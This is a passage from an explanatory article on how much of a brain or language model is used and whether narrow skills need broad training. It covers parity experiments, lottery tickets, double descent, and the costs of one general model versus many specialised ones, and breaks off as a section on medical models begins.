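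Firing rates also vary by cell type. Yu and colleagues describe very sparse firing among the main neurons of some cortical layers, moderate firing in another layer, and high rates in certain cells that inhibit their neighbours. An average of one spike per second, or of 0.16, therefore doesn't describe a typical neuron, and we can't infer from it how many neurons go unused for a year.

Some synapses are silent even when the neurons they connect are active. In 2022 Vardalaki and colleagues reported that roughly a quarter of the synapses they examined in the visual cortex of adult mice lacked the receptors that normally carry signals to a resting neuron. Neuroscientists had expected such synapses mainly in young animals, whose brains form many connections and later lose some of them. The researchers made silent synapses work by activating both sides of the synapse at the same time, which suggests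 that adult mice keep them in reserve for learning.

If so, these synapses seem to be room for new learning. Counting them would not show how much existing knowledge, such as a language someone learned at school and never speaks, goes unused. The result also comes from one type of neuron in one region of the mouse brain, so it does not establish the fraction in people.

### What people remember

The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986, from experiments on what people remember of the things they read and see, that an adult's long-term memory holds about a billion bits. He also estimated that people add to it at roughly two bits per second. At that rate, and without forgetting, a person would take about 24 years of 16-hour days to accumulate a billion bits.

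Two bits per second is a very small part of what reaches the senses. Raichle gives estimates of 10^10 bits per second arriving at the retina, about 10^6 leaving the eye, and 100 or fewer reaching conscious awareness. If these figures are roughly right, people keep only a few percent of what they consciously notice.

The estimate of 4.7 bits per synapse comes from Bartol and colleagues (2015), who measured synapses in the rat hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. They compared pairs of synapses that connected the same two neurons on the same branch, and so should have had nearly the same history of activity. The synapses in each pair were so similar in size that the researchers calculated synapses could have about 26 distinguishable sizes, which is equivalent to about 4.7 bits (log2 26).

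For the whole brain, this gives the 4.7 × 10^14 bits mentioned earlier, or 470,000 times Landauer's estimate. The two figures measure different things, so the gap does not show that 99.9998% of the brain's memory is empty. Landauer counted what people could show they remembered in tests, which leaves out most of what they learn about moving and seeing. The brain may also store the same information in many synapses to protect it against noise and cell death. Synapses process signals as well as storing information. If their sizes depend on one another, multiplying 4.7 bits by the number of synapses overstates the total.

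The 4.7 bits measure how finely a synapse's strength can vary, so they are more comparable to the 16 bits that a computer uses to store a parameter than to the 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter that researchers have measured in language models. Those lower figures measure what models demonstrably learned. Landauer's billion bits is closer to them in kind, and at 2 bits per parameter, a model with half a billion parameters could hold as much. This is little evidence about the relative abilities of people and models, since one total comes from human memory tests and the other from invented biographies.

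Neither Landauer's total nor the number of synapses measures how much of a person's knowledge is ever used. The comparison with language models is also uneven. Unlike a language model, a brain serves only one person, so nobody else can use an accountant's ability to swim.

| Measure | Brain | Language model | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active share | About 0.3% of cortical neurons strongly active at once, or up to a few percent on generous assumptions | About 7% of feed-forward neurons in Nemotron-H; 5% of parameters in Mistral Large 4 | Roughly. All are small, but the units, time windows and definitions of "active" differ |
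| Needed share | One hemisphere can support conversation and schooling after early surgery, with lasting losses of movement and vision | Half of Llama-3.2-1B's feed-forward neurons were enough to match its original loss on Python after retraining | Partly. Both cases involve relearning, but the tasks differ, and surgeons remove diseased tissue, not the least useful tissue |
| Exercised share, counted in units | Unknown for neurons; roughly a quarter of the sampled synapses in adult mice were silent | Over 30% of neurons were inactive for a million tokens in one model trained to be sparse | No. Silent synapses may be a reserve for learning, and the model's training probably caused much of its surplus |
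| Exercised share, counted in knowledge | Unknown | Unknown; depends heavily on whether one user or all users count | No. Nobody has measured either |
| Storage per connection | Up to about 4.7 bits per synapse | Usually 16 bits per parameter, of which models have learned to use about 2 to 3.6 in tests | Only the 4.7 and the 16, since both describe precision, not learned content |

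## Why a narrow skill can need broad training

The active, needed and exercised shares all describe a system that has finished learning. Parts that a task no longer uses may still have been essential for learning the skill. If so, a developer who leaves those parts out from the start will save less than the finished system suggests, and may not get the skill at all.

Some skills are built from simpler ones, as long division is built from multiplication and subtraction. According to the argument for broad training, a learner picks up the simpler skills faster from examples that show each of them alone. A child shown only the questions and final answers of thousands of long divisions would have great trouble working out the method. A learner trained only on the final skill may therefore need many more examples, or fail to learn it.

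This argument supports a limited kind of breadth, since long division requires multiplication but not French. It favours training on everything only if some of the necessary parts lie outside the domain's obvious boundaries, or if nobody can list them beforehand.

### Learning parity from its parts

Michaud and colleagues tested the argument on an artificial task that involves computing the parity of bits, which is 0 if an even number of them are 1 and 1 if an odd number are. Each input has control bits and task bits. Each control bit stands for a simple subtask, which is to compute the parity of the task bits at certain fixed positions. If several control bits are on, the answer is the parity of all the task bits used in their subtasks.

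In a small version with two control bits and six task bits, the first simple task might use positions 1 and 4, and the second positions 2 and 6:

| Control bits | Task bits | Bits that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | 1 0 1 1 0 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 | 1 0 1 1 0 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 0 1 | 1, 1, 0 and 1 | 1 |

Training gives the network only the inputs and the right answers, so it has to learn which positions count. The answer to the combination is also the parity of the answers to the two simple tasks, 0 and 1. A network that can already do the simple tasks therefore only has to learn to take the parity of their answers.

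The real experiment used four control bits and 64 task bits. Each simple task depended on four positions, so the combination depended on 16. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks, each with two layers of 128 neurons, on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the combination. Of these, 27 learned the combination within 2 × 10^9 examples, and they typically needed no more than 2 × 10^8. Another 40 networks were trained on the combination alone, and none learned it within 2 × 10^9 examples. The combination made up only a fifth of the mixture, so the successful networks had typically trained on far fewer examples of it than the networks trained on it alone.

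Parity is hard to learn because a partial solution is almost no better than none. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than guessing, since the missing bit reverses the answer half the time. There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 positions out of 64, but 4.9 × 10^14 ways to choose 16. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the networks computed the simple parities in their first layer and combined them in the second, instead of learning the 16-bit parity directly.

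The results from one-layer networks partly fit this explanation. Only 19 of 40 learned the combination from the mixture, and they took much longer. But they still learned it faster than networks trained on the combination alone, even though they had no second layer in which to combine the simple answers. Some of the mixture's benefit must have another cause, which the experiment does not identify.

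Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects this strong. They point out that in many domains, developers can train a specialist on that domain's data alone, and that self-driving cars do not need a broad collection of text. Parity is close to a worst case because it gives no partial credit, whereas most real skills do. For example, a translator who knows half the words is much better than one who knows none. Michaud and colleagues also note that the best models for mathematics and code know about Roman history and home cooking. But the extra tasks in the experiment were all parts of the target skill, so nothing in it suggests that Roman history helps with code.

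The right built-in assumption could also have solved the problem, without broad data. Knowing beforehand that the answer was a parity would have been more useful than having two billion examples, because someone could then have found the 16 positions by solving linear equations with only about 70 examples of the combination.

### Larger to learn than to run

The networks trained on the mixture were no larger than those trained on the combination alone, so the difference in results came from the data. Whether a network needs more parameters to learn a skill than to perform it is a separate question. Network size and the breadth of training data can vary independently, so showing that learning a skill takes a larger network would not show that it takes broader data.

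The best-known work on size began with a puzzle. Researchers could often prune over 90% of a trained network's weights without harming its accuracy, but when they trained a network of the pruned shape from scratch, it learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that could match it if trained alone, because the subnetwork's starting weights happen to suit it. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket, and found them as follows:

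1. Give a network random starting weights and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove a share of the weights, choosing those closest to zero.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their starting values and train again.

Frankle and Carbin usually repeated the last three steps many times, removing about 20% of the remaining weights in each round. In a network with 266,000 weights that recognised handwritten digits, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest loss on held-out images 38% sooner than the full network. A ticket with 3.6% of the weights did about as well as the full network. When they gave the 21% ticket new random starting weights, it took 2.5 times as long to train and was half a percentage point less accurate. The ticket's performance therefore depended on its original starting weights as well as on which connections were kept.

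Frankle and Carbin conjectured that large networks are easier to train because they contain more subnetworks, which makes them more likely to contain one that happens to train well. They said they had not tested this. Their method doesn't save computation in training a small network, because a developer has to train the large one to find the right subnetwork. Pruning a network to 3.6% of its weights takes about 15 rounds of training if each round keeps 80% of the remaining weights (0.8^15 is about 0.035).

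The hypothesis in its original form did not hold for larger networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested it on ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs. Tickets reset to their starting weights reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network and hardly better than randomly chosen subnetworks (73.1%). But tickets could match the full network if reset to the weights it had early in training. The full network apparently learns something at that stage that a ticket cannot easily learn alone.

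Much of what it learns may be which weights should be positive and which negative. Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Sign-In to the Lottery*, took a ResNet-50 from which a pruning method had removed 90% of the weights during training, leaving it 74.7% accurate. They then retrained the remaining connections from several different starting points:

| Starting weights | Accuracy after retraining |
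|---|---|
| Random | 70.6% |
| Learned sizes, random signs | 70.9% |
| Learned signs, random sizes | 74.9% |

Two other pruning methods gave a similar pattern. The signs take up one bit per remaining weight, yet together with the choice of connections they accounted for the whole difference. Gadhikar and colleagues also developed a method that helps small networks learn better signs on their own, which improved accuracy considerably but did not close the gap.

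In language models, the extra parameters seem to be useful for only part of the training. Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, pruned models during pretraining and got close to the best results when they began after 25% of the computation and stopped at 75%. They could predict the final loss from

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where D is the number of training tokens, N is the average number of parameters over the whole of training, and the other letters are fitted constants. Suppose a model has 100 million parameters for half of its training and 20 million for the other half. By this rule it should end with about the same loss as a model with 60 million throughout, though it is only a third of the size to run. The saving comes after training, because both models take the same computation to train. Most of the models in the study had fewer than half a billion parameters,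 so the rule may not hold for much larger ones.

A network may not need all the extra parameters at once. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, kept most of a model's weights at zero throughout training, but regularly removed the smallest nonzero weights and added new connections at random. With 75% of its weights at zero, a model has 60 million nonzero weights at any time, but training can select them from 240 million possible connections. When text was limited and the models trained on it up to 16 times, this method matched the accuracy of ordinary training with about 8 to 10 times less computation, counting only the nonzero weights.

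Sparse training can also take more computation than ordinary training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers trained models with very few nonzero weights to make their workings easier to understand. The parts needed for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such research, reports that this kind of training currently takes substantially more computation. The sparse models were much sparser than most of Wu and colleagues', and their developers were not trying to save computation.

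### Double descent

Researchers once had a strong reason to expect oversized networks to do badly. A model with too few parameters misses the pattern in its training data, while one with too many also fits the noise, which is called overfitting. Textbooks therefore showed error on new data as a U-shaped curve when plotted against model size, with the best model somewhere in the middle.

As *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021) explains, the error can peak when the model first becomes large enough to fit all of its training data exactly, then fall again as the model grows further. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this double descent in 2019, although *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) mentions examples in simple models from the 1990s. Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back to 1989.

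Curve fitting shows how this can happen. Given ten noisy points, exactly one polynomial with ten coefficients passes through all of them, and it may swing wildly between them. With 1,000 coefficients, infinitely many polynomials pass through the points, and the training procedure can pick a smooth one.

Researchers disagree about why training tends to find solutions that generalise well. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives the common view that the usual training methods favour simple solutions, though no one specifies this preference. Wilson thinks this plays a minor part. He cites experiments in which researchers drew random weights until some fitted the training data, and the resulting networks performed competitively on new data. He argues that in a larger network, solutions that generalise well take up a larger share of the possible settings, so almost any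 method is likely to find one.

*Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) argues that double descent does not contradict the U-shaped curve in textbooks, because statisticians developed that curve mainly for predictions at the same inputs as in the training data, and the second descent appears only with new inputs.

The rise in error can also be a sign of poor training settings. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models on only 200 million tokens, repeated several times. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then increased weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, to as much as about 30 times its usual strength, and the loss fell steadily as models grew.

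Kim and colleagues also give the clearest example of a system that needs more parameters to train than to run. They trained eight models of 300 million parameters each (2.4 billion in total), averaged their predictions, and distilled the group into one model of 300 million. That model kept 83% of the group's advantage over the best single model of its size. It also did better than their estimate for a single model of unlimited size trained directly on the same text.

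These results come from models with little data for their size. Wilson notes that many large language models have more. The 8-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 2,000 for each parameter. Double descent therefore removes an old objection to large networks, but it doesn't show that a language model needs its size, and it is no evidence that a narrow skill needs broad data.

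### Preferences instead of restrictions

Wilson draws a general lesson about design. Developers have often restricted a model in advance to the kinds of solution they expect. He would let the model represent almost any solution and give it a mild preference for simple ones, which he calls a soft inductive bias. His main example is a polynomial with many terms and the loss

loss = misfit to the data + Σ γ^j × wj², added up over all powers j

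where wj is the coefficient of x^j and γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the loss when it belongs to x, and 32,768 when it belongs to x^15. When the data lie on a straight line, a straight line has the lowest loss. When they follow a complicated curve, the model can still use the higher powers. Wilson compared this model, with powers up to 15, with an unpenalised one of the same size and with one restricted to powers up to 2. On three problems of differing complexity, the penalised model was as good as the others or better, whatever the amount of data.

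He also cites networks that predict molecular properties that don't change when a molecule is rotated. Networks given a preference for solutions with this symmetry often did as well as networks with the symmetry built in. When the symmetry was only approximate, or absent, the networks with the preference did much better.

The theory behind this is a bound on how much worse a solution can do on new data than on its training data. If errors are measured from 0 to 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

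true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n]

Here n is the number of training examples, h is the solution that training found, and P(h) is the weight given to that solution before seeing the data. Suppose P(h) is 1/2 raised to the number of bits needed to describe h. With 100,000 examples and δ at 5%, a solution of 1,000 bits can do at most 5.9 percentage points worse on new data than on the training data. For a solution of 100,000 bits, the limit is 59 points, which is nearly useless. The formula does not include the number of other solutions the model could have represented, so flexibility in itself does no harm.

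But the bound applies only to a solution that training has found. The 16-position parity takes about 49 bits to describe, so by the same calculation it would do at most 1.4 points worse on new data than on the training data. Yet none of the 40 networks found it when trained only on examples of the combination. A flexible model that favours simple solutions can still fail if no gradual path leads to the right one. Restricting the model or adding easier tasks may then let it succeed.

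### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI researchers repeatedly built human knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helped at first but later held progress back. General methods that could use more computation then overtook these programs, because computation kept getting cheaper. The machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones.

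Sutton's examples support general methods, which are different from general models. The 1997 machine could only play chess. A Go program that learns by playing against itself has no built-in strategy, but it trains only on Go. These examples are therefore compatible with training a specialist model on narrow data, as long as its developers let the model learn the details itself.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He gave the example of convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image because an object can appear anywhere in it. For a black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels, a layer that connects every pixel to an output of the same size has over a million weights, while one that reuses a 3-by-3 pattern of weights has only nine. Brooks claimed that having to learn this regularity would multiply the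 computation by many orders of magnitude, though he gave no measurements. Sutton had already acknowledged that modern vision networks keep convolution and some similar assumptions.

Wilson partly answers this. He cites a finding that trained vision transformers, which don't have the restriction built in, can respond more consistently to shifted images than convolutional networks do. They can evidently learn the regularity, but the finding doesn't show how much extra data or computation they used.

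Brooks also argues that learning from data often just moves the human work to collecting and labelling examples or designing the network, and that a fair comparison has to count everything each method requires. The same applies to broad training, where a developer doesn't have to decide what a model should know but still has to gather and process much more data.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem settles

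The no-free-lunch theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues used in their case for specialists, shows why some built-in preference is unavoidable. Suppose a function takes two binary inputs and returns 0 or 1, and a learner has seen the answers for three of the four input combinations. Two functions fit those answers, one for each possible value of the fourth. If both functions are equally likely, no learner can predict the fourth answer correctly more than half the time.

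Wilson replies that real problems tend to have short descriptions, unlike most of the functions the theorem averages over, and that neural networks are also biased towards solutions with short descriptions. He points out that developers once used different designs for images, text and tables, but increasingly use transformers for all of them. A language model trained only on text can forecast series of numbers about as well as some models built for that purpose.

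This is a good answer to the claim that the theorem rules out a successful generalist, but it doesn't show that one set of preferences is best for every real task. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) says that whether a built-in assumption helps depends on the truth about the data. Convolution suits photographs, but it would be useless or worse if someone scrambled the pixels in a fixed order, as in LeCun's thought experiment with the optic nerve. A restriction is worth building in when developers are sure that it holds and when learning it would take a lot of data or computation. Few people could write down such restrictions for legal advice or programming.

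### When tasks interfere

The negative transfer that Goldfeder and colleagues warn of can arise even in a model with a single weight, w. Suppose two tasks have losses of (w − 1)² and (w + 1)², so the first needs w = 1 and the second needs w = −1. Training on both together leads to w = 0, where each loss is 1, although training on either task alone could reduce its loss to zero. If both tasks needed w = 1, examples of one would teach the model the other. Whether tasks help or harm each other depends on how closely their ideal weights agree.

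A second weight would remove the conflict, provided the model could tell which task it was doing. Interference therefore comes partly from a shortage of capacity, so training on broader data can require a larger network. In a multilingual model of fixed size, adding languages can at first help those with little text of their own, because related languages share vocabulary and grammar, but beyond some point performance falls in all languages. Making the model larger reduces this decline.

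Telling tasks apart also mattered in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with junk text, where marking the useful text undid much of the damage from the junk. Junk is an extreme case because it shares nothing with the useful facts, whereas French and Spanish, or algebra and physics, have much more in common.

How much real skills have in common is also the main uncertainty about whether narrow models can match broad ones. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. A model's apparent generality may come from many separate, task-specific mechanisms, in which case developers should in principle be able to transfer the relevant ones to a competent specialist. Or it may come from a single algorithm that the model applies to everything, which would make it much harder to build a specialist as strong as the generalist. The parity networks give little evidence for either possibility, because the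 researchers designed the task so that its parts would combine. Real domains probably contain some of both, and the proportion may well differ between chess, which a program can learn from the game alone, and legal advice, which draws on most of what people write about.

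## Whether one general model costs less than many specialised ones

A company can benefit from broad training without running a broad model for every request. It could use one generalist for everything, train a separate specialist for each domain, or adapt specialists from an existing generalist. Which option is cheapest depends on the number of domains, the number of requests and how soon a better model becomes available.

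### What each option costs

total cost = training + adaptation + (price per request × requests) + (storage and upkeep per month × months)

Adaptation includes collecting examples, fine-tuning, pruning or distilling the model, and testing the result. Storage is mainly the memory a model occupies while idle. Upkeep covers monitoring, staff and new tests whenever something changes.

| Cost | One generalist | Separate specialists | Specialists adapted from a generalist |
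|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Once, on broad data | Once per domain, from scratch | Once, on broad data |
| Adaptation | Little or none | None | Once per domain |
| Price per request | High if the model is large | Low | Low |
| Storage | One large model | One small model per domain | One small model per domain |
| Upkeep | One model | Every specialist, plus a way to send each request to the right one | Every specialist, plus a way to send each request to the right one |

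Suppose it costs $200,000 to train a small specialist from scratch, $1 million to train a small generalist, and $50,000 to adapt that generalist to one domain. Six specialists would cost $1.2 million, while training the generalist and adapting it to the same six domains would cost $1.3 million. With seven domains, the generalist would be cheaper, at $1.35 million against $1.4 million. But many developers let anyone download their generalists for free. A company that starts from one of those pays only the $50,000 for each domain, so adaptation is cheaper even for a single domain.

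A company that rents a large general model also pays towards its training through the price of each request. The developer spreads that training cost across all its customers, whereas a company that trains its own specialised model has to recover the whole cost from one domain.

### When a specialist pays for itself

Suppose a company rents a generalist for $2.00 per thousand requests. For $50,000, it could adapt a small model that handles the same requests for $0.20 per thousand. It would save $1.80 per thousand, so the number of requests needed to recover the $50,000 is

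$50,000 ÷ $1.80 = 27,778 thousand, or about 27.8 million

The company may not have long to reach this total. If a better generalist replaces the specialist after six months, the company needs about 4.6 million requests a month to recover its $50,000. With one million a month, it would recover only $10,800.

Small differences in quality can matter more than the price. If the specialist fails on one more request per thousand than the generalist, and each failure costs $1 of somebody's time to fix, the saving falls to $0.80 per thousand requests and the break-even point rises to 62.5 million requests. With two more failures per thousand, the specialist never pays for itself. Most benchmarks are far too small to detect that difference of 0.2 percentage points.

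Other changes move the break-even point. If the generalist's price fell to $1.00, the saving would again be $0.80. If the specialist cost $3,000 a month to maintain, the company would have to handle 37.8 million requests in the six months, or 6.3 million a month, to break even.

### Splitting one model into sixteen

The most direct comparison of the three options comes from Apple. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, held the computation for training constant and asked how much of it should go to shared training before a model splits into specialists. Their method has four steps:

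1. Sort a large collection of web text into 16 domains of similar size, using software that groups passages by meaning.
2. Train one model on text from all the domains.
3. Make 16 copies and continue training each on one domain only.
4. Send each new request to the copy whose domain is closest to the opening words.

If the shared stage uses D tokens and each copy then trains on D′ tokens, the total is D + 16D′. Setting D′ to zero gives an ordinary generalist, and setting D to zero gives 16 specialists trained from scratch.

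Seto and colleagues first ran a small-scale test with two made-up phone books, each with 80,000 entries pairing a random name with a random 22-digit number. The model had 12.9 million parameters. When the books were identical, more shared training was always better. When they had half their entries in common, or none, and training was short, accuracy was highest with 20–40% of the training shared and fell towards zero with more. With twice as much training, copies that split early memorised everything.

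The researchers attribute the fall to the two books together containing too much information for one model. But two books with no entries in common contain about 11.7 million bits of phone numbers, or 0.9 bits per parameter, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about 2 bits per parameter after enough repetition. The model may therefore have had enough capacity but too little training.

#### When to split

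For real text, Seto and colleagues trained models with 100 million to 2.7 billion parameters and fitted a formula for the loss on one domain:

L = E₀ + E_Δ + A/(D′^α₁ + cD^α₂) + B/N^κ

N is the number of parameters, and E₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and training. The third term shrinks with either kind of training, and the last with the size of the model. E_Δ is a penalty for remaining general:

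E_Δ = E_p × 1/(1 + (N/N_s)^γ₁) × 1/(1 + (D′/D_s)^γ₂)

The remaining letters are fitted constants. If both γ₁ and γ₂ are 1, a model of size N_s with no specialised training has a penalty of half E_p. Training it on D_s tokens from the domain halves the penalty again. A larger model also reduces the penalty, but more shared training doesn't.

When Seto and colleagues fitted the formula to models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, it predicted the losses of the 2.7-billion-parameter models with an average error of 0.012. This is a good fit, but it doesn't prove that the penalty exists in this form, because they designed the formula to give generalists a higher minimum loss than specialists.

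Splitting starts to help when

K × ∂L/∂D = ∂L/∂D′, at D′ = 0

where K is the number of domains. The left side is K times the rate at which one more token of shared training changes the loss, and the right side is the rate for one more token of specialised training. The factor K is there because a token of shared training improves the model for every domain, whereas specialised training has to be paid for separately in each copy. With 16 domains and enough computation left for 16 billion tokens, the developer can give one model 16 billion mixed tokens or give each copy one billion from its own domain.

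Because the domains are of similar size, the 16 billion mixed tokens include about a billion from each. The shared model trains on as much legal text, for example, as the legal copy would, plus 15 billion tokens from other domains. The legal copy can do better only if those other tokens, on balance, cause negative transfer. Splitting reduces this problem by giving each domain its own set of weights, but those extra weights take much more storage.

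Larger models have more capacity, and the formula implies that they should split later. The best time to split also depends on the total training budget. With a larger budget, a developer should share training for more tokens but a smaller fraction of the total, so splitting as soon as it begins to help is usually too early.

#### What splitting gained

Specialists trained from scratch did much worse than the alternatives when the model had 1.3 billion parameters and the budget was 120 to 360 billion tokens. Copies that split after about 40 billion shared tokens did about as well as an ordinary generalist, and later splits did better. (A model with only 125 million parameters could do without shared training, provided it trained for a very long time for its size.)

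In the main comparison, each option used about the same amount of training computation. The scores below are averages over eight sets of multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions.

| Option | Parameters run per token | Parameters stored | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1.3B generalist | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion | 62.3% |
| Sixteen 1.3B copies | 1.3 billion | 20.8 billion | 64.3% |
| One 2.7B generalist | 2.7 billion | 2.7 billion | 64.2% |
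| Sixteen 2.7B copies | 2.7 billion | 43.2 billion | 65.6% |
| One 6.7B generalist | 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 65.1% |

The 16 smaller copies did as well as a generalist twice the size of each one, so they could answer at about half the price per request, but together they took up nearly eight times as much storage. Splitting helped more with predicting specialised text, where it lowered perplexity by an average of 9.3% across five kinds of text. The improvement was largest in law (from 5.76 to 4.85) and smallest in mathematics (from 8.14 to 7.81).

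Seto and colleagues also state that at large budgets, standard training needs up to 50 times as much data to match split training. This claim appears only in a chart and its caption, and they describe no experiment that trained a generalist on 50 times the data, so it is probably an extrapolation from the formula. If so, it depends heavily on the penalty for remaining general, because a generalist improves very slowly as it approaches its minimum loss. No amount of data would let it match a specialist whose loss was even slightly below that minimum. A multiple of 50 is therefore compatible with the gains they measured, which were about two percentage points or less.

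#### What the comparison leaves out

The 16 copies of the 2.7-billion-parameter model take up about 86 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, compared with 13 gigabytes for the 6.7-billion-parameter generalist that they narrowly beat. A mixture of experts with 43 billion parameters, 2.7 billion of them active, would have been a fairer comparison because it would match the copies in both storage and computation per token. Seto and colleagues also split a small mixture of experts into 16 copies, which lowered its perplexity by 2.2%, but the copies again used more storage, 16 times as much as the single model.

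Routing also causes errors. Classifying a passage by its first 32 tokens gave the same domain as classifying the whole passage 88% of the time, but this fell to 71% with only the first 16 tokens. A conversation that moved from tax to cooking might need to switch copies partway through. A company could save memory by keeping only the copies it uses most. Keeping seven of the 16 copies, chosen to suit the tests, lowered average accuracy by about a percentage point or less in most cases.

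The comparison also leaves out the work after pretraining. Each of the 16 models would need training to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and testing before release.

However, splitting lets separate copies train at different times on cheaper, unconnected machines, an advantage that the computation totals don't show. A single model needs many processors working closely together throughout training. For the 1.3-billion-parameter models, which took over 7,000 hours of processor time to train, only 47% of the training had to happen before the split. The owners of private data could also confine it to one copy.

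### When distillation pays

Seto and colleagues' copies were as large as the model they came from. A developer who wants a smaller specialist can prune or distil the original model. Pruning worked better than distillation for predicting Python.

Distillation requires extra computation to train the larger model, called the teacher, and to run it on the text used to train the smaller one, the student. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) found that distillation could be more efficient than ordinary training if the teacher already existed or would serve many students. If a developer had to train a teacher for a single student, it was generally better to put all the computation into training the student directly.

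Suppose a teacher takes 100 units of computation to train. Each student distilled from it takes 10 units, including the computation used to run the teacher, while ordinary training would take 15 units to reach the same quality. One student would take 110 units by distillation and 15 by ordinary training. At 20 students, both methods would take 300 units. If another company has already released a suitable teacher, distillation saves five units on every student.

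The saving also depends on how long the student trains. Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training matched distillation once there was enough data and computation, and that the amount of computation required was higher for larger students. They also found that a better teacher could produce a worse student if the gap between their abilities was too large. These results come from general pretraining, so they are only indirect evidence about specialists for law or medicine, where suitable training text may run out much sooner.

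### Small models in agents

The demand for cheap specialists may come mainly from agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly to plan work and use software tools. One instruction from a person can lead to dozens of calls, many of them routine. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* that small models should handle most of these calls. They count a model as small if it can run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough for one person. In 2025, most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters met this definition.

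This is a position paper from NVIDIA, which has a commercial interest in the question. The company sells processors for running both large and small models, and the paper recommends several NVIDIA products, including two families of small models and software for serving them.

The argument for small specialised models starts from the claim that an agent uses little of what a general model can do. Developers write long prompts to confine the model to a few tasks and a fixed output format, such as a command that another program will read. A model that can write in five formats is no more useful here than a model that always writes in the required one, and it may occasionally choose the wrong format. A small model fine-tuned on the required format could therefore be more reliable as well as cheaper.

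Belcak and colleagues estimate that serving a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. That is plausible for ordinary models, because computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The saving is smaller when the large model is a mixture of experts. Mistral Large 4, for instance, uses about seven times as many parameters per token as the small model, although it needs 150 times as much memory.

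They also point out that an agent produces its own training data. A company can record the calls its agent makes to a generalist, remove private information, group similar calls, and fine-tune a small model for each group, using a suggested 10,000 to 100,000 examples. They would keep the generalist for open-ended conversation and difficult planning.

"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates that small models could handle about 60% of the calls in MetaGPT, 40% in Open Operator and 70% in Cradle, all open-source agents. The estimates are based on reading about what the agents do, not on replacing calls and measuring the results. If the 60% is right and every call costs the same, the average saving in the earlier example falls from $1.80 to $1.08 per thousand calls, and the break-even point rises to about 46 million calls. The real saving would probably be lower still,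 because the calls left for the generalist are likely to be the longest.

#### Objections to small models

Belcak and colleagues discuss several objections, including that a large model will outperform a small one of the same generation on any language task, however narrow, because performance improves predictably with size. They reply that this rule assumes both models have similar designs and training, and that fine-tuning can make the small one good enough. They add that agents break difficult problems into steps too simple to need a deep understanding of language.

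Which side is right then depends on how simple the steps are and how reliable each one has to be. An agent that makes 20 calls completes the whole job 82% of the time if each call has a 99% chance of success, but only 67% of the time if each has a 98% chance. Many of the paper's examples also compare new small models with older or weaker large ones. Its evidence on tool use includes a model with 8 billion parameters that beat GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. This shows that small models have improved, but a company choosing a model today would compare them with current generalists.

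The objection about economies of scale is harder to answer, because a provider with millions of customers can keep its processors busy all day, while a company's specialist may sit idle at night. Suppose a rented processor costs $2 an hour and can run the specialist on 10,000 requests an hour, which gives the $0.20 per thousand in the earlier example. If only 1,000 requests arrive each hour, the cost rises to $2.00 per thousand, the same as the generalist, and the company never recovers its $50,000.

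A busy specialist does not have this problem. If the company rents one processor for six months, it breaks even at about 4.9 million requests a month instead of 4.6 million. But ten specialists on ten processors would each need that many requests to break even. One solution is to keep a single small model in memory and give each task its own small set of additional weights, known as an adapter. All ten specialists can then share a processor, though they look more like variants of one generalist than like separate models.

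Belcak and colleagues accept that economies of scale are a valid objection and say "the jury is still out", although they expect better scheduling software and cheaper infrastructure to help small models. They also concede that the industry may keep using large generalists because it has already invested so much in them. Some of that investment gives generalists a real advantage, since a company that rents one doesn't need staff who can run a model.

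### A test in medicine

Medicine should suit specialised models because it has its own vocabulary, plenty of text and customers who would pay for better answers. Four studies from 2026 compared general and medical models, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

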